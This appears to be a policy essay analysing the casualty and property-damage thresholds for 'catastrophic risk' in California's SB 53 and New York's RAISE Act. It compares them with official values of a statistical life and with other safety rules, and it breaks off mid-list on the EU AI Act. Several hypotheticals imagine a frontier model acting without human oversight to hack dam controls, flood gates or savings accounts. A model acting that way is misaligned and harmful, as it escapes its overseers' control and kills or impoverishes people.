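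One practical reason to leave the addition out is that a law relying on official values would have to name an agency and a year, and that choice would sometimes decide the result. An incident with 30 deaths and $600 million of damage comes to $1.03 billion at DOT's value but $951 million at the figure reported for the EPA. A developer or judge applying SB 53 has the difficult task of counting casualties and valuing property, but does not have to assign a dollar value to each death.

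### An injury is worth a fraction of a death

The implied rate differs even more from agency practice because the casualty test counts a serious injury the same as a death. The rate is $20 million per person killed *or seriously injured*, whereas the official values are for deaths alone. Agencies value an injury at a fraction of a death, depending on its severity.

DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) calls for injury values comparable to those for deaths. The department grades injured people on a medical scale by their worst injury and assigns each grade a fraction of the value of a statistical life. A serious injury counts for 0.105 of that value. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the department's truck and bus regulator, also uses fractions to calculate the cost of crashes. FMCSA (2026) adds medical bills, lost productivity and similar costs separately.

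Consider two hypothetical incidents that both involve the kind of conduct SB 53 covers. In a gas attack, terrorists release a chemical weapon they built with expert help from a frontier model. It seriously injures 51 people, all of whom survive, and damages no property. In a dam attack, a frontier model acting without human oversight hacks a dam's controls. The flood kills 50 people, seriously injures nobody else and destroys exactly $1 billion of property.

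The gas attack passes the casualty test. The dam attack fails both tests because its 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage equal the thresholds but don't exceed them. At DOT's current value, the deaths in the dam attack come to $710 million, which brings the total harm to $1.71 billion. At about $1.49 million per serious injury, the harm in the gas attack is about $76 million. In dollar terms, the dam attack, which SB 53 leaves out, does more than 22 times as much harm as the gas attack, which it includes.

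The result depends on which injuries a court would count as "serious", so the table repeats the comparison for four of the department's grades. The moderate grade matters if a court would count broken bones as serious, because doctors grade many fractures as moderate.

| Grade of injury | Share of the value of a statistical life | Value of one injury | Value of 51 injuries | Harm in the dam attack compared with the gas attack |
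|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | $34 million | 50 times |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | $76 million | 22 times |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | $193 million | 9 times |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | $429 million | 4 times |

Medical bills and lost earnings would narrow the gap a little. Adding $1 million for each person in the gas attack would raise its total to $127 million. The dam attack would still be 13 times as bad, even with no such costs added to its total.

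Most of the gap comes from treating injuries like deaths, not from keeping deaths and dollars separate. If the gas attack had killed all 51 people, the harm would have been $724 million, and the dam attack would have been only 2.4 times as bad. The remaining factor of about 9.5 is the ratio between the values of a death and a serious injury on the department's scale. A legislature could fix this part of the gap by giving injuries less weight than deaths in the casualty test, without putting a dollar value on either.

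The dam attack is also an unusual case, chosen because it is at the corner of the rectangle. A flood that killed 50 people would almost certainly injure others seriously, and a single serious injury would bring the count to 51. But less contrived incidents give a similar result. A cyberattack that killed 20 people, seriously injured 30 and destroyed $900 million of property would also fail both tests, although its harm would total about $1.23 billion, or 16 times that of the gas attack.

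Whether halving the casualty test reversed the order of the two tests also depends on how many of the casualties are injuries. At DOT's value, 100 casualties are worth more than $1 billion only if at least 67 of them are deaths and the rest are serious injuries. In a gas attack or a bombing, the injured usually outnumber the dead. For incidents like those, the casualty test was already the easier one to meet at 100 people, so cutting it to 50 did not reverse the order.

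### What the rate says about legislators' values

The implied rate is a reasonable check on whether the two tests are badly out of proportion. If a law set its casualty test at 50 people and its dollar test at $5 million, the rate would be $100,000 per person, and critics could fairly object that the law treated a warehouse fire as equal to a massacre. SB 53 has no such mismatch for deaths. Its rate of $20 million per person is about 1.4 times DOT's value, a small difference given that HHS's range runs from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

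The check gives a different answer for injuries. If 50 serious injuries were as bad as $1 billion of damage, each would be worth $20 million, 13 times what DOT assigns. On the department's scale of fractions, a death would be worth about $190 million. Very likely, no legislator believed this. The drafters probably used "killed or seriously injured" because it is a familiar way to describe the size of a disaster, without intending a comparison with property.

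Halving only the casualty figure doubled California's implied rate within eight days in July 2025. This made the definition more sensitive to harm to people relative to harm to property, which legislators may well have wanted, but it doesn't follow that they had come to value people twice as highly. By comparison, DOT's value of a statistical life rose by less than 4% between its 2024 and 2025 figures.

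New York's implied rate also doubled, but the reason is clearer. Matching California's definition explains the change completely, and lawmakers didn't need any view on how to weigh lives against property to make it.

The first RAISE Act's figures, 100 people and $1 billion, imply $10 million per life. That is also the answer in the EPA's textbook example, and it lies between DOT's values for 2016 and 2017. Both matches are weak evidence of the figure's origin, because dividing $1 billion by 100 gives a round number, and official values have varied enough over the years to match many such results.

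The rate also depends on which losses the dollar test counts, and SB 53 may leave out lost business. Merck's costs from NotPetya, for example, were split almost evenly between lost sales and other expenses. If only the expenses counted as property damage, an incident with the same split would meet the dollar test only when total losses reached about $1.9 billion, and the implied rate would be about $38 million per person. Legislators could change the rate considerably by redefining property, without changing either threshold.

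When agencies apply the official values, they also weight deaths by probability, which SB 53's harm threshold does not do. An agency multiplies the value of a statistical life by the expected number of deaths, so a 10% chance of killing 45 people counts as 4.5 deaths, or about $64 million, and a 1% chance of killing 60 people counts as 0.6 deaths, or about $8.5 million. SB 53 ranks these two risks the other way around. The 1% chance can be a catastrophic risk if it is foreseeable and material, but the 10% chance cannot be one without enough property damage, because 45 deaths are too few. This makes sense because the law is meant to single out the largest events, while economists at DOT and HHS are estimating expected losses.

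A legislator could have voted for SB 53 while valuing a life at $5 million or at $50 million, or while refusing to compare lives with property at all. To find out what rate of exchange a legislator accepts, someone would have to ask about mixed cases, such as whether 40 deaths with $900 million of damage are worse than 51 deaths with none.

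## Can deaths and property loss fairly share one scale?

Scholars of risk regulation have argued for decades about whether governments should compare deaths with money. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act largely avoid that argument, because either enough casualties or enough property damage meets their threshold, without converting one into the other. But the dollar test is unfair in a different way, because the same destruction meets it sooner in a rich city, where property is worth more, than in a poor one. The casualty test counts every person once in both places.

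### The case for pricing risk openly

Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the basic argument for putting a monetary value on the risk of death. Officials have to choose how strict a safety rule should be, and each choice puts a value on that risk, "even if they do so only implicitly". Suppose officials adopt a rule that costs $300 million and prevents 20 deaths, then turn down a stricter version that would cost another $200 million and prevent two more. They have accepted a cost of $15 million per death prevented and refused one of $100 million. In Sunstein's view, they have used a value between the two. Writing that value down lets other people check it.

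Refusing to put a dollar value on lives can backfire. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a 1982 dispute in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi took part. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous substances. It regarded the lives the rule would save as "too sacred to value", so it counted only the earnings and medical expenses that each death would cost. On those figures, the costs exceeded the benefits, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi's value of a statistical life, then $3 million, was about ten times OSHA's figure. With that value, the benefits exceeded the costs even on the budget office's other assumptions, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

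The story is good evidence against OSHA's method, but it does not show that every agency needs a price for deaths. OSHA did use a dollar figure, and it chose a poor one. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, notes that American law often sets precautions by other standards, such as requiring an activity to be safe or as much protection as is feasible. In 1981, for example, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and held that the law required the agency to protect workers as far as feasible, without weighing the benefits against the costs. Sunstein accepts that such rules exist, citing the Clean Air Act's required "margin of safety" in air-quality standards in The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*.

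Defenders of pricing can correctly answer that a feasibility standard also stops requiring more protection at some point, and that anyone can calculate the cost per death there. But the calculation does not show that this price guided the decision. Dividing SB 53's $1 billion by its 50 people likewise does not show that the resulting figure guided the choice of thresholds.

Another argument for pricing is that it would save more lives for the same money. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, report this argument to attack it. According to one study, the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by first funding the measures that save lives most cheaply. John Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". Heinzerling and Ackerman reprint the study's figures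 for eleven pollution controls at paper mills, which range from $0 to $99 billion per year of life saved. They add that the government had never proposed any of the eleven, so the high figures did not show waste in actual rules.

The general point holds despite that criticism. If two programmes cost the same and one prevents ten times as many deaths, more people will die if officials choose the other. But this comparison needs only a count of deaths. Officials need a dollar value when deciding whether to spend the money at all, or whether to spend it on something other than safety.

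### What the critics say a price leaves out

Heinzerling, a law professor, and Ackerman, an economist, point out that nobody can buy the right to kill someone for $6.3 million, the official value of a life when they wrote. Defenders of the figure reply that it is only for pricing small risks, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death at $6.30. Heinzerling and Ackerman answer that one-millionth of an infinite value is still infinite.

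People drive across town to save $20 on groceries, even though the drive slightly raises their risk of dying. If any risk of death had an infinite cost, no saving could justify the trip. Someone can believe that life is not for sale and still accept that people trade small risks for ordinary benefits.

Heinzerling and Ackerman argue more convincingly that a single value per death ignores how freely people accept a risk. They compare a day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old legal limit. Each carries about the same risk of death, somewhat under one in a million, so that value gives all three the same weight. But skiers choose their risk freely, construction workers often need the job, and nobody agrees to arsenic in the water supply. The victims of a nerve agent made with a model's help would not have agreed to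 their risk either.

An economist could answer by using a higher value for risks that other people impose. Agencies already adjust their values for some kinds of death. According to Viscusi, the EPA provisionally added 50% for cancer, while British guidance doubled the value without giving supporting evidence. Viscusi and two colleagues estimated the premium at about 21%. A similar premium for lack of consent would formally answer the objection, but someone would have to choose its size. The critics could fairly say that this choice is the moral judgement they were asking for.

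The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a more basic objection to the method. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* (1993), she argues that human life and environmental quality are not mere commodities, and that treating them as commodities in an analysis ignores their proper roles in public life. *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a university handout, describes her wider theory that people value things in different ways, that markets suit only some of those ways, and that selling a thing can make it impossible to value it in the others. For example, if defendants could buy acquittals, an acquittal would no longer show that the court had found the person not guilty.

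She also questions what wages reveal. The *Discussion Questions on "Values, Risks and Market Norms"*, a teaching guide to one of her essays, point out that she finds an ambiguity in the claim that workers find a risk "acceptable". A roofer may take a dangerous job because the alternative is unemployment, without thinking it acceptable that the employer provides no harness. The wage reflects the roofer's decision to take the job but not the roofer's opinion about the missing harness.

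Some critics doubt that the wage premium exists. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, supports the economist Peter Dorman's argument that workers do not get higher pay for deadlier jobs. Viscusi disagrees. He acknowledges that journals and researchers favour some results over others, but says that his estimates stay close to the official values after he corrects for this. He also cites a study of people who changed jobs, which found no significant difference in the implied value between those who moved to riskier work and those who moved to safer work.

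But Viscusi also reports that for workers in high-risk jobs, the value of life implied by wages is far below the average of about $9 million, while for some in safer jobs it is $20 million or more. An economist may conclude that workers in high-risk jobs mind danger less or have less money to spend on avoiding it. Anderson's distinction suggests that many of them had fewer options. We can't tell from the wage figures alone which explanation is right.

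The hardest question for the critics is what to do when money is limited. A city with $10 million may have to choose between a flood wall and a new library, and the council can't settle that choice by agreeing that lives are not commodities. Heinzerling and Ackerman argue that people should decide together as citizens instead of adding up what each would pay as a consumer. They describe students of the philosopher Mark Sagoff who opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would have skied there if someone had built it. Their spending would have misrepresented their view of whether to build it. This is a good reason to let a council vote, though its members would still need some way to judge how much protection is enough.

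### Two alarms with no price between them

Critics of putting deaths and property loss on one scale have less to object to in the either-or threshold than defenders do. Each test can be met without the other, so a legislator can vote for both without believing that any amount of property makes up for a death. Legislators also chose the figures by voting, which is closer to the collective decision that Heinzerling and Ackerman recommend than to a survey of what people would pay.

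Two of the critics' concerns remain. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite the philosopher Henry Richardson, who values democratic decisions because people can revise their views as they exchange reasons. The committee papers on SB 53 contain no reasons for the figures, so the vote had less of that benefit. A critic could also object that one term, "catastrophic risk", covers both 51 deaths and the loss of a billion dollars from an exchange's accounts, but applying the same legal duty to both does not imply that they have the same moral importance. A fire brigade goes out to both an empty warehouse and an occupied house, which does not mean that the two fires are equally bad. Large property losses also harm people when the property is their homes or a hospital's equipment.

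Defenders of open pricing have more reason to complain about how developers assign safety staff. SB 53 requires a developer to plan for both mass casualties and large property losses, but its safety staff is limited. If it can assign ten more engineers either to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or to test whether it can hack autonomously, it has to weigh lives against property, and the harm threshold gives no guidance on how. Sunstein's point about implicit values applies to that decision, which the company makes internally. The Act does not require the company to publish the value it placed on each kind of harm.

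A single test in dollars would give developers a common measure for deaths and property loss, but it would require the legislature to price deaths and would bring back most of the critics' objections. Removing the dollar test would satisfy people who would reserve "catastrophic" for harm to humans, but it would leave out an attack like NotPetya, which cost billions of dollars and caused no confirmed deaths.

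### The same flood in two cities

The dollar test has a problem whatever one thinks about pricing lives. Suppose two hypothetical cities each have 50,000 homes and 125,000 residents. A frontier model acting without human oversight hacks the flood gates above both cities. The floods destroy 2,000 homes in each, but everyone gets out in time. The average home is worth $3 million in one city and $200,000 in the other, the figures Sunstein uses to illustrate a rich and a poor community.

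| | Rich city | Poor city |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a home | $3 million | $200,000 |
| Loss when 2,000 homes are destroyed | $6 billion | $400 million |
| Destroyed homes needed to pass the dollar test | 334 | 5,001 |
| Residents who have lost their homes at that point | About 835 | About 12,500 |
| People killed or seriously injured needed to pass the casualty test | 51 | 51 |

The flood in the rich city causes six times the damage needed to meet the dollar threshold, while the flood in the poor city causes less than half the amount needed. The rich city would meet the threshold after losing fewer than one in 100 homes, but the poor city would have to lose one in ten.

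These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the price of a home includes the land, which the flood does not destroy. If the buildings alone are worth $1 million and $150,000, the dollar test requires 1,001 destroyed homes in the rich city and 6,667 in the poor one. The gap falls from a factor of 15 to just under seven. It would be smaller if a court used the cost of rebuilding, since building materials cost about the same in both places. But when a wrongdoer damages a building, California courts generally award the lower of the repair cost and the fall in market value, and in a poor area the lower figure is often the fall in value. SB 53 does not specify which measure applies.

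Market value is also a poor guide to how badly a loss affects people. Sunstein notes that losing an average home may reduce welfare as much in the poor community as in the rich one, or more. The owner of the $3 million home is more likely to have savings, good insurance and somewhere else to stay. Similarly, if a model acting alone steals $300 from each of two million people's savings, the $600 million total fails the dollar test, even though $300 may be most of what some of them had. Stealing $1.1 million from each of 1,000 investors would pass, because the total is $1.1 billion.

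The casualty test partly makes up for the way the dollar test disadvantages poor places. Poor districts are often crowded and have weaker buildings, so a disaster that destroys 5,000 homes there would usually kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The disadvantage remains mainly when people escape injury, as in a flood with good warning or a cyberattack on bank accounts.

The gap in property values between rich and poor places matters less for forecasts than for events that have already happened. A developer assessing whether its model could hack flood gates has to consider every city that uses similar equipment, including rich ones, so the risk would qualify as catastrophic even if the most likely target were poor. The gap could still change the result for systems found mostly in poor places, such as an old type of pump or a payment service for people without bank accounts. After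 a real attack, the location is fixed, so a poor city's flood would not count as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk unless enough people were hurt.

One remedy is to give losses in poor places extra weight. Sunstein discusses such "distributional weights" for government grants to protect homes. A weight of 15 would make the average homes in the two cities count equally, but someone would have to calculate a weight for every place and kind of property. Legislators could more easily add a test for the number of people who lose their homes.

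### How the value of a life rises with income

The casualty test avoids a similar problem with the value of a statistical life. People with more money usually pay more for safety, so estimates based on their choices come out higher. The income elasticity is the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. Estimates for American workers run from 0.5 to over 1, according to Viscusi. For someone with four times the income, the value of a statistical life is twice as high if the elasticity is 0.5 and four times as high if it is 1.

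International differences are larger. A review by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found a median of $7 million in American studies, in year 2000 dollars, and about $1.4 million in Indian ones. Viscusi says in *The VSL Is Not Too High* (2018), a letter to the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, that the American value should exceed those of almost all other countries because Americans have higher incomes. He means that a government should regulate according to what its own citizens would pay, which does not imply that an American's death is a greater loss to the world.

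According to the same letter, the Department of Transportation's official value rose from $1.4 million in 1983, in 2017 dollars, to over $9 million in 2013. Rising incomes explain part of the increase, but Viscusi also blames the agencies' attachment to their older figures, which measured lost earnings.

Within the United States, agencies generally value everyone's life at the same average figure. According to Sunstein, supporters say this treats people as equals, counts harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, and avoids the insult of an official table that values some lives less. They also say it shifts some protection towards people who could not have paid for it.

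The public seems to dislike valuing some people's lives less than others'. In a side calculation for an air pollution plan, the EPA once tested a value per life that was 37% lower for people over 65. It dropped the lower value after an outcry over the "senior discount".

The main objection to using a single dollar value for every life is that it can make poor people pay for more safety than they want. Suppose poor car buyers would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $1 million per statistical life. If the government uses $10 million for everyone, it may require a safety feature that removes this risk but adds $100 to the price of each car. Sunstein argues that such a rule harms those buyers unless they lacked information or misjudged the risk. If the government or richer people pay for the feature, the poor buyers gain.

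Sunstein had earlier been less favourable to a single value. In *Valuing Life*, he proposed higher values for programmes that mainly benefit the wealthy and lower ones for those that mainly benefit the poor, though he already made an exception for poor people who pay little or none of the cost. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) says that what people will pay is usually the right measure when the people a rule protects also bear its cost.

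The AI laws are far from that situation. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue are the first to pay for writing frameworks and assessing models. They may pass some of the cost on to customers, but a person injured in a chemical attack may never have used the model. The objection to a single value is therefore weak here.

The casualty test goes further than giving every life a single dollar value, because it counts people without using dollars. In his examples, Sunstein uses $20 million per statistical life for wealthy communities and $1 million for poor ones. A law that converted deaths to dollars at those rates and applied above $1 billion would cover an event that killed 51 people in a wealthy community, but in a poor one it would take 1,001 deaths. Under SB 53, the threshold is 51 deaths in either community, whatever the victims' age, health or income.

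### Deaths and damage outside the state

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act refer to "people" and "property" without limiting the count to state residents, Americans or events in the United States. An attack that killed 51 people in Lagos would meet the casualty threshold. This scope is broader than that of most federal cost-benefit analysis, where guidance has usually told agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents.

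Developers seem to have only a weak argument for leaving foreign victims out of their assessments under the disclosure duties. A state legislature normally makes law for its own territory, and courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct elsewhere. But the disclosure duties govern what the developer assesses and publishes, and counting foreign victims does not regulate anyone abroad. SB 1047 limited its cyberattack category to infrastructure that mattered to the state, but SB 53 does not include that limit.

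Counting harm worldwide makes the casualty test more equal but the dollar test less equal. Property prices differ more between countries than between most American cities, and the dollar value of foreign losses also depends on the exchange rate. Damage of €900 million is $945 million at $1.05 per euro, which fails the dollar test, and $1.035 billion at $1.15, which passes. The Acts do not say which day's rate to use.

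### Is the threshold value-neutral?

Almost everyone agrees that an attack that kills 51 people is terrible. Some would point to the suffering and others to the violation of the victims' rights, but they can support a law against such attacks without settling that disagreement. An either-or threshold makes agreement easier still because it doesn't require them to agree on the dollar value of a life. In that limited sense, it is more neutral than a formula that uses the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life.

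But people who agree that mass death is terrible can still disagree about where to set the threshold. The right threshold depends partly on how much work it is reasonable to demand of developers to reduce a danger, and on how far one trusts them to do it without a legal duty. The definition also puts a model that could help kill 51 people in the same category, catastrophic risk, as one that could help kill most of humanity. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than any number of smaller disasters would probably want a separate category for it, with stricter duties.

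Choosing what to count is just as contestable. The casualty test gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. Neither test covers mass surveillance or a stolen election if nobody is hurt and no property is lost, however many people it affects. Damage to nature counts only as property damage. If a model sabotaged an oil terminal and the spill killed a million wild seabirds, the terminal's repair bill would count, but the birds probably would not. Economists have tried to price such losses. Heinzerling and Ackerman mention an estimate of more than $250 per household for preventing the extinction of the bald eagle. They and Anderson reject that method, but they would hardly think the loss should count for nothing.

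The laws set no exchange rate between deaths and dollars, but they still reflect choices about how to compare harms. Legislators decided not to add deaths and damage together, and they measured property loss in dollars without adjusting for the owners' wealth, so the same destruction meets a dollar threshold more easily where property is expensive. Adding a threshold for the number of people who lose their homes would reduce that advantage, but legislators would then have to decide how high to set it and whether a family that can afford a hotel should count the same as one that cannot.

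## How do other safety rules draw the line?

Rules for weapons, ships, chemical plants and terrorism insurance also set thresholds in deaths or money, and their dollar figures are at least a hundred times lower than SB 53's. In several of them, a single death meets the threshold. Most of these thresholds determine when somebody has to report or investigate an accident, so their low figures do not show that the AI laws set theirs too high. The designs of these rules may be more useful to a legislator than their figures. Some have several tiers, one counts disruption as well as damage, and a few set a numerical limit on the probability of a disaster. No version of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act sets such a limit.

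### One death or $10 million

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is a standard for judging hazards in the weapons, vehicles and software the military buys. A hazard is "catastrophic", the worst of four severity categories, if it could cause one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The next category starts at $1 million, or at injuries that could put three people in hospital, and the one below that starts at $100,000 or one lost working day.

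The military standard sets an either-or threshold like SB 53's, with an implied rate of $10 million per death. The first RAISE Act had the same implied rate, but the military figure has changed too much over time for the match to be meaningful. The 2000 edition of the standard suggested a threshold of $1 million. The 2012 edition raised the dollar figures but kept the threshold of one death, so the implied rate rose tenfold.

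According to the Naval Safety Command, the Navy's most serious class of accident, Class A, involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million of property damage. The Defense Department's rule for ranking hazards during design uses the same casualty test but sets the damage threshold at $10 million. The department can use both thresholds without valuing a sailor's life differently in each, because the rules have different purposes. One ranks hazards that may never cause an accident, and the other classifies accidents that have happened, so officials could reasonably want a different number of cases in the top category of each.

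The military standard also counts injuries towards its dollar test. It defines monetary loss as the total estimated cost of repairs, clean-up, personal injury or illness, environmental liabilities and any known fines. Suppose an explosion could wreck $9.5 million of equipment and injure two people, at a combined cost of $600,000 for the injuries. The total is $10.1 million, so the hazard is catastrophic, although neither loss would be enough alone. SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, so the injuries would add nothing to its dollar total.

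### Ships, chemical plants and terrorism insurance

American shipping law sets two thresholds for accidents. Under the U.S. Code's *Marine casualties and reporting* section, those in charge of a vessel must report any death, serious injury or material loss of property within five days. The accident becomes a "major marine casualty" if it kills at least six people, destroys a powered vessel of 100 gross tons or more, or causes property damage "initially estimated" at $2 million or more. A serious threat from hazardous materials also qualifies, if the Coast Guard's commandant and the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board agree that the threat exists. The government must then notify the states and tribes that the accident may affect within 24 hours.

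The law relies on the first estimate of the damage, so nobody has to wait for the final repair bill to classify the accident. SB 53 has no such rule, and the cost of a cyberattack can take a year to establish.

In 2018, Congress raised the dollar threshold in the marine rule from $500,000 to $2 million but left the death threshold at six. The ratio between the two thresholds therefore rose from about $83,000 per death to about $333,000.

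The main European law on accidents at chemical plants is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after an Italian town that a factory contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It defines "major accident" without using figures, covering events such as a major fire or explosion that lead to "serious danger to human health or the environment". An annex sets the figures that determine which accidents a member state must report to the European Commission. A state must report an accident if it kills one person, if injuries keep six people from inside the plant or one from outside it in hospital for at least 24 hours, or if it causes at least €2 million of property damage inside the plant or €500,000 outside.

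The annex therefore sets a lower threshold for harm to neighbours than for harm to workers, except when someone dies. This fits Heinzerling and Ackerman's argument that risks people have not accepted deserve more weight. A plant's owner and staff at least know about the danger and get something in return.

Two of the directive's tests multiply the number of people affected by the hours of disruption. An accident qualifies if people have to leave or stay indoors for more than two hours and the product is at least 500, as when 100 people stay indoors for five hours. It also qualifies if it cuts off drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours and the product is at least 1,000.

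American terrorism insurance law sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries. *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* created a federal backstop that pays part of insurers' losses after a very costly attack. The Secretary of the Treasury must first certify the event as an act of terrorism, which requires that it be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure and that insured losses exceed $5 million. These losses include workers' compensation but not life or health insurance. A gunman who killed 60 people in a public park might therefore cause too little insured loss for certification, unless claims from injured workers or lawsuits against the park's owner brought the total above $5 million.

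The program covers only certified attacks, and federal payments start only if those attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. That threshold is 40 times the dollar threshold for certification. Each insurer must also bear its own deductible before it receives any payment.

The table compares these rules with the current AI laws.

| Rule | Casualty test | Dollar test | Implied rate | Legal effect |
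|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" | 1 death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | $10 million | Helps decide which official must accept the risk |
| US Navy, Class A | 1 death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more | $2.5 million | Puts the accident in the most serious class |
| US major marine casualty | 6 deaths | $2 million or more | $333,000 | Notice to states and tribes within 24 hours |
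| Seveso III, outside the plant | 1 death, or 1 person in hospital for a day | €500,000 or more | €500,000 | Member state reports to the Commission |
| Seveso III, inside the plant | 1 death, or 6 people in hospital for a day | €2 million or more | €2 million per death; €333,000 per person in hospital | Member state reports to the Commission |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | None | More than $5 million, insured losses only | None | Treasury may certify the attack |
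| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Developer must assess the risk and publish a framework |

SB 53's casualty threshold is roughly 8 to 50 times as high as those in the older rules, while its dollar threshold is 100 times as high as the military standard's and 500 times as high as the marine rule's. Compared with the older rules, the AI laws raise the threshold for property damage more than the threshold for harm to people.

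### Why the reporting lines are so low

Reporting an accident takes little effort, and investigators learn more from many small accidents than from a few disasters. If European governments reported only chemical accidents that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people, the Commission might wait years for its next report, and inspectors elsewhere would not hear about a faulty valve that killed one worker in the meantime. The directive also encourages governments to report near misses that meet none of its numerical thresholds, if doing so could help prevent major accidents.

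Reporting rules also apply after the event, when someone can count the dead, whereas SB 53's harm threshold applies to forecasts. No developer of a capable model could rule out even one death. If legislators lowered the threshold to one death, developers would therefore have to plan for almost any crime that a model could commit unsupervised, which would leave safety staff less time for the risk of an epidemic.

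The fairest comparison is between these rules and SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. On that list, one injury is enough if it results from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights. But suppose criminals set a model to attack a hospital network without supervision, and 40 patients die. Nobody has stolen the weights, the model has done what its users wanted, and it has not deceived its developer. The deaths are too few to meet the harm threshold, so on the natural reading the developer has nothing to report. A rule like Seveso III's would have made the incident reportable at the first death.

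### Counting how likely the harm is

All the thresholds in the table measure severity. The military standard combines severity with probability, because it defines risk as a combination of the two. Engineers give each hazard one of five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "improbable", with a sixth for hazards that they have eliminated. They then read off the risk from a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
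|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The military rates a hazard that will probably put three people in hospital as a high risk. It gives the lower rating of serious to a hazard that could kill someone but has only a remote chance of doing so. Before the military exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must formally accept the risk. If the risk is serious or high, representatives of the people who will use the equipment must also agree.

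Under the standard, numerical probabilities are preferable where good data exist, but engineers without such data may use verbal descriptions. The standard treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, and its appendix suggests figures for the other levels. "Frequent" means at least a 10% chance over the life of an item, and "remote" means between one in a million and one in a thousand.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not license a commercial space launch if the expected number of casualties among the public is more than 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, counting deaths and serious injuries equally. Analysts calculate this number by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the number of people it would probably hurt, then adding up the results. A 1-in-1,000 chance of hurting one person and a 1-in-100,000 chance of hurting 100 people each contribute 0.001, so either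 alone would be ten times the limit.

An average of this kind treats one death in each of 100 accidents as equal to 100 deaths in one accident. Many people think the single large accident is worse. The FAA has extra requirements for failures with severe consequences, and regulators of chemical plants often use a graph called an F-N curve. For each number of deaths, N, the curve shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a downward-sloping limit on the graph, so larger accidents must be rarer.

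Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one point for such a limit in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The risk from an industrial site would be intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people was likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. California's threshold is also 50 deaths, but nothing in the committee papers connects the two. Analysts often extend the British limit with the formula F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is F = 0.001/N², which requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times as rare.

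### Two risks compared

Suppose two models are each in use for one year. Both could carry out the kind of cyberattack that SB 53 covers, and neither attack would cause much property damage or any nonfatal injuries. The first has a 20% chance of causing an attack that kills 48 people. The second has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one that kills 5,000.

The first risk is not catastrophic under SB 53, because 48 deaths are too few. The second is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, although a developer might argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance is not material. The first company could therefore leave the attack out of its framework, even though the expected number of deaths is 9.6, compared with 0.5 for the second model.

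| Measure | 20% chance of 48 deaths | 1-in-10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not a catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, if foreseeable and material |
| Expected deaths | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| MIL-STD-882E, with the appendix's figures | High | Serious |
| FAA launch limit | 96,000 times over | 5,000 times over |
| British limit, extended | 960 times over | 50 times over |
| Dutch guideline | About 460,000 times over | 2.5 million times over |

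The multiples mean little on their own, because regulators wrote these limits for a single launch or chemical site, while millions of people may use one model. The ranking of the two risks is more informative. Every measure except SB 53 treats the first risk as grave, and all but the Dutch guideline rank it above the second.

The British and Dutch lines give different results because they reflect different views of how much worse large accidents are than small ones. 5,000 deaths are about 100 times as bad as 48 on the British line, but more than 10,000 times as bad on the Dutch line, enough to outweigh the difference in probability. A legislature that adopted a probability limit for AI would have to choose between such views. SB 53 does not require this choice, but it makes the number 50 decisive.

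There is still a good argument for a severity line. Ordinary law already deals with likely harms to small groups, and companies expect to pay for them. A company has less reason to guard against a disaster that would probably never happen during its existence and would bankrupt it if it did. On this view, SB 53 is right to concentrate on such disasters. The argument is weaker where it leaves likely, smaller harms to ordinary law, because a 20% chance of 48 deaths is hardly an ordinary business risk.

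### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act has a reporting line much like Seveso III's. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
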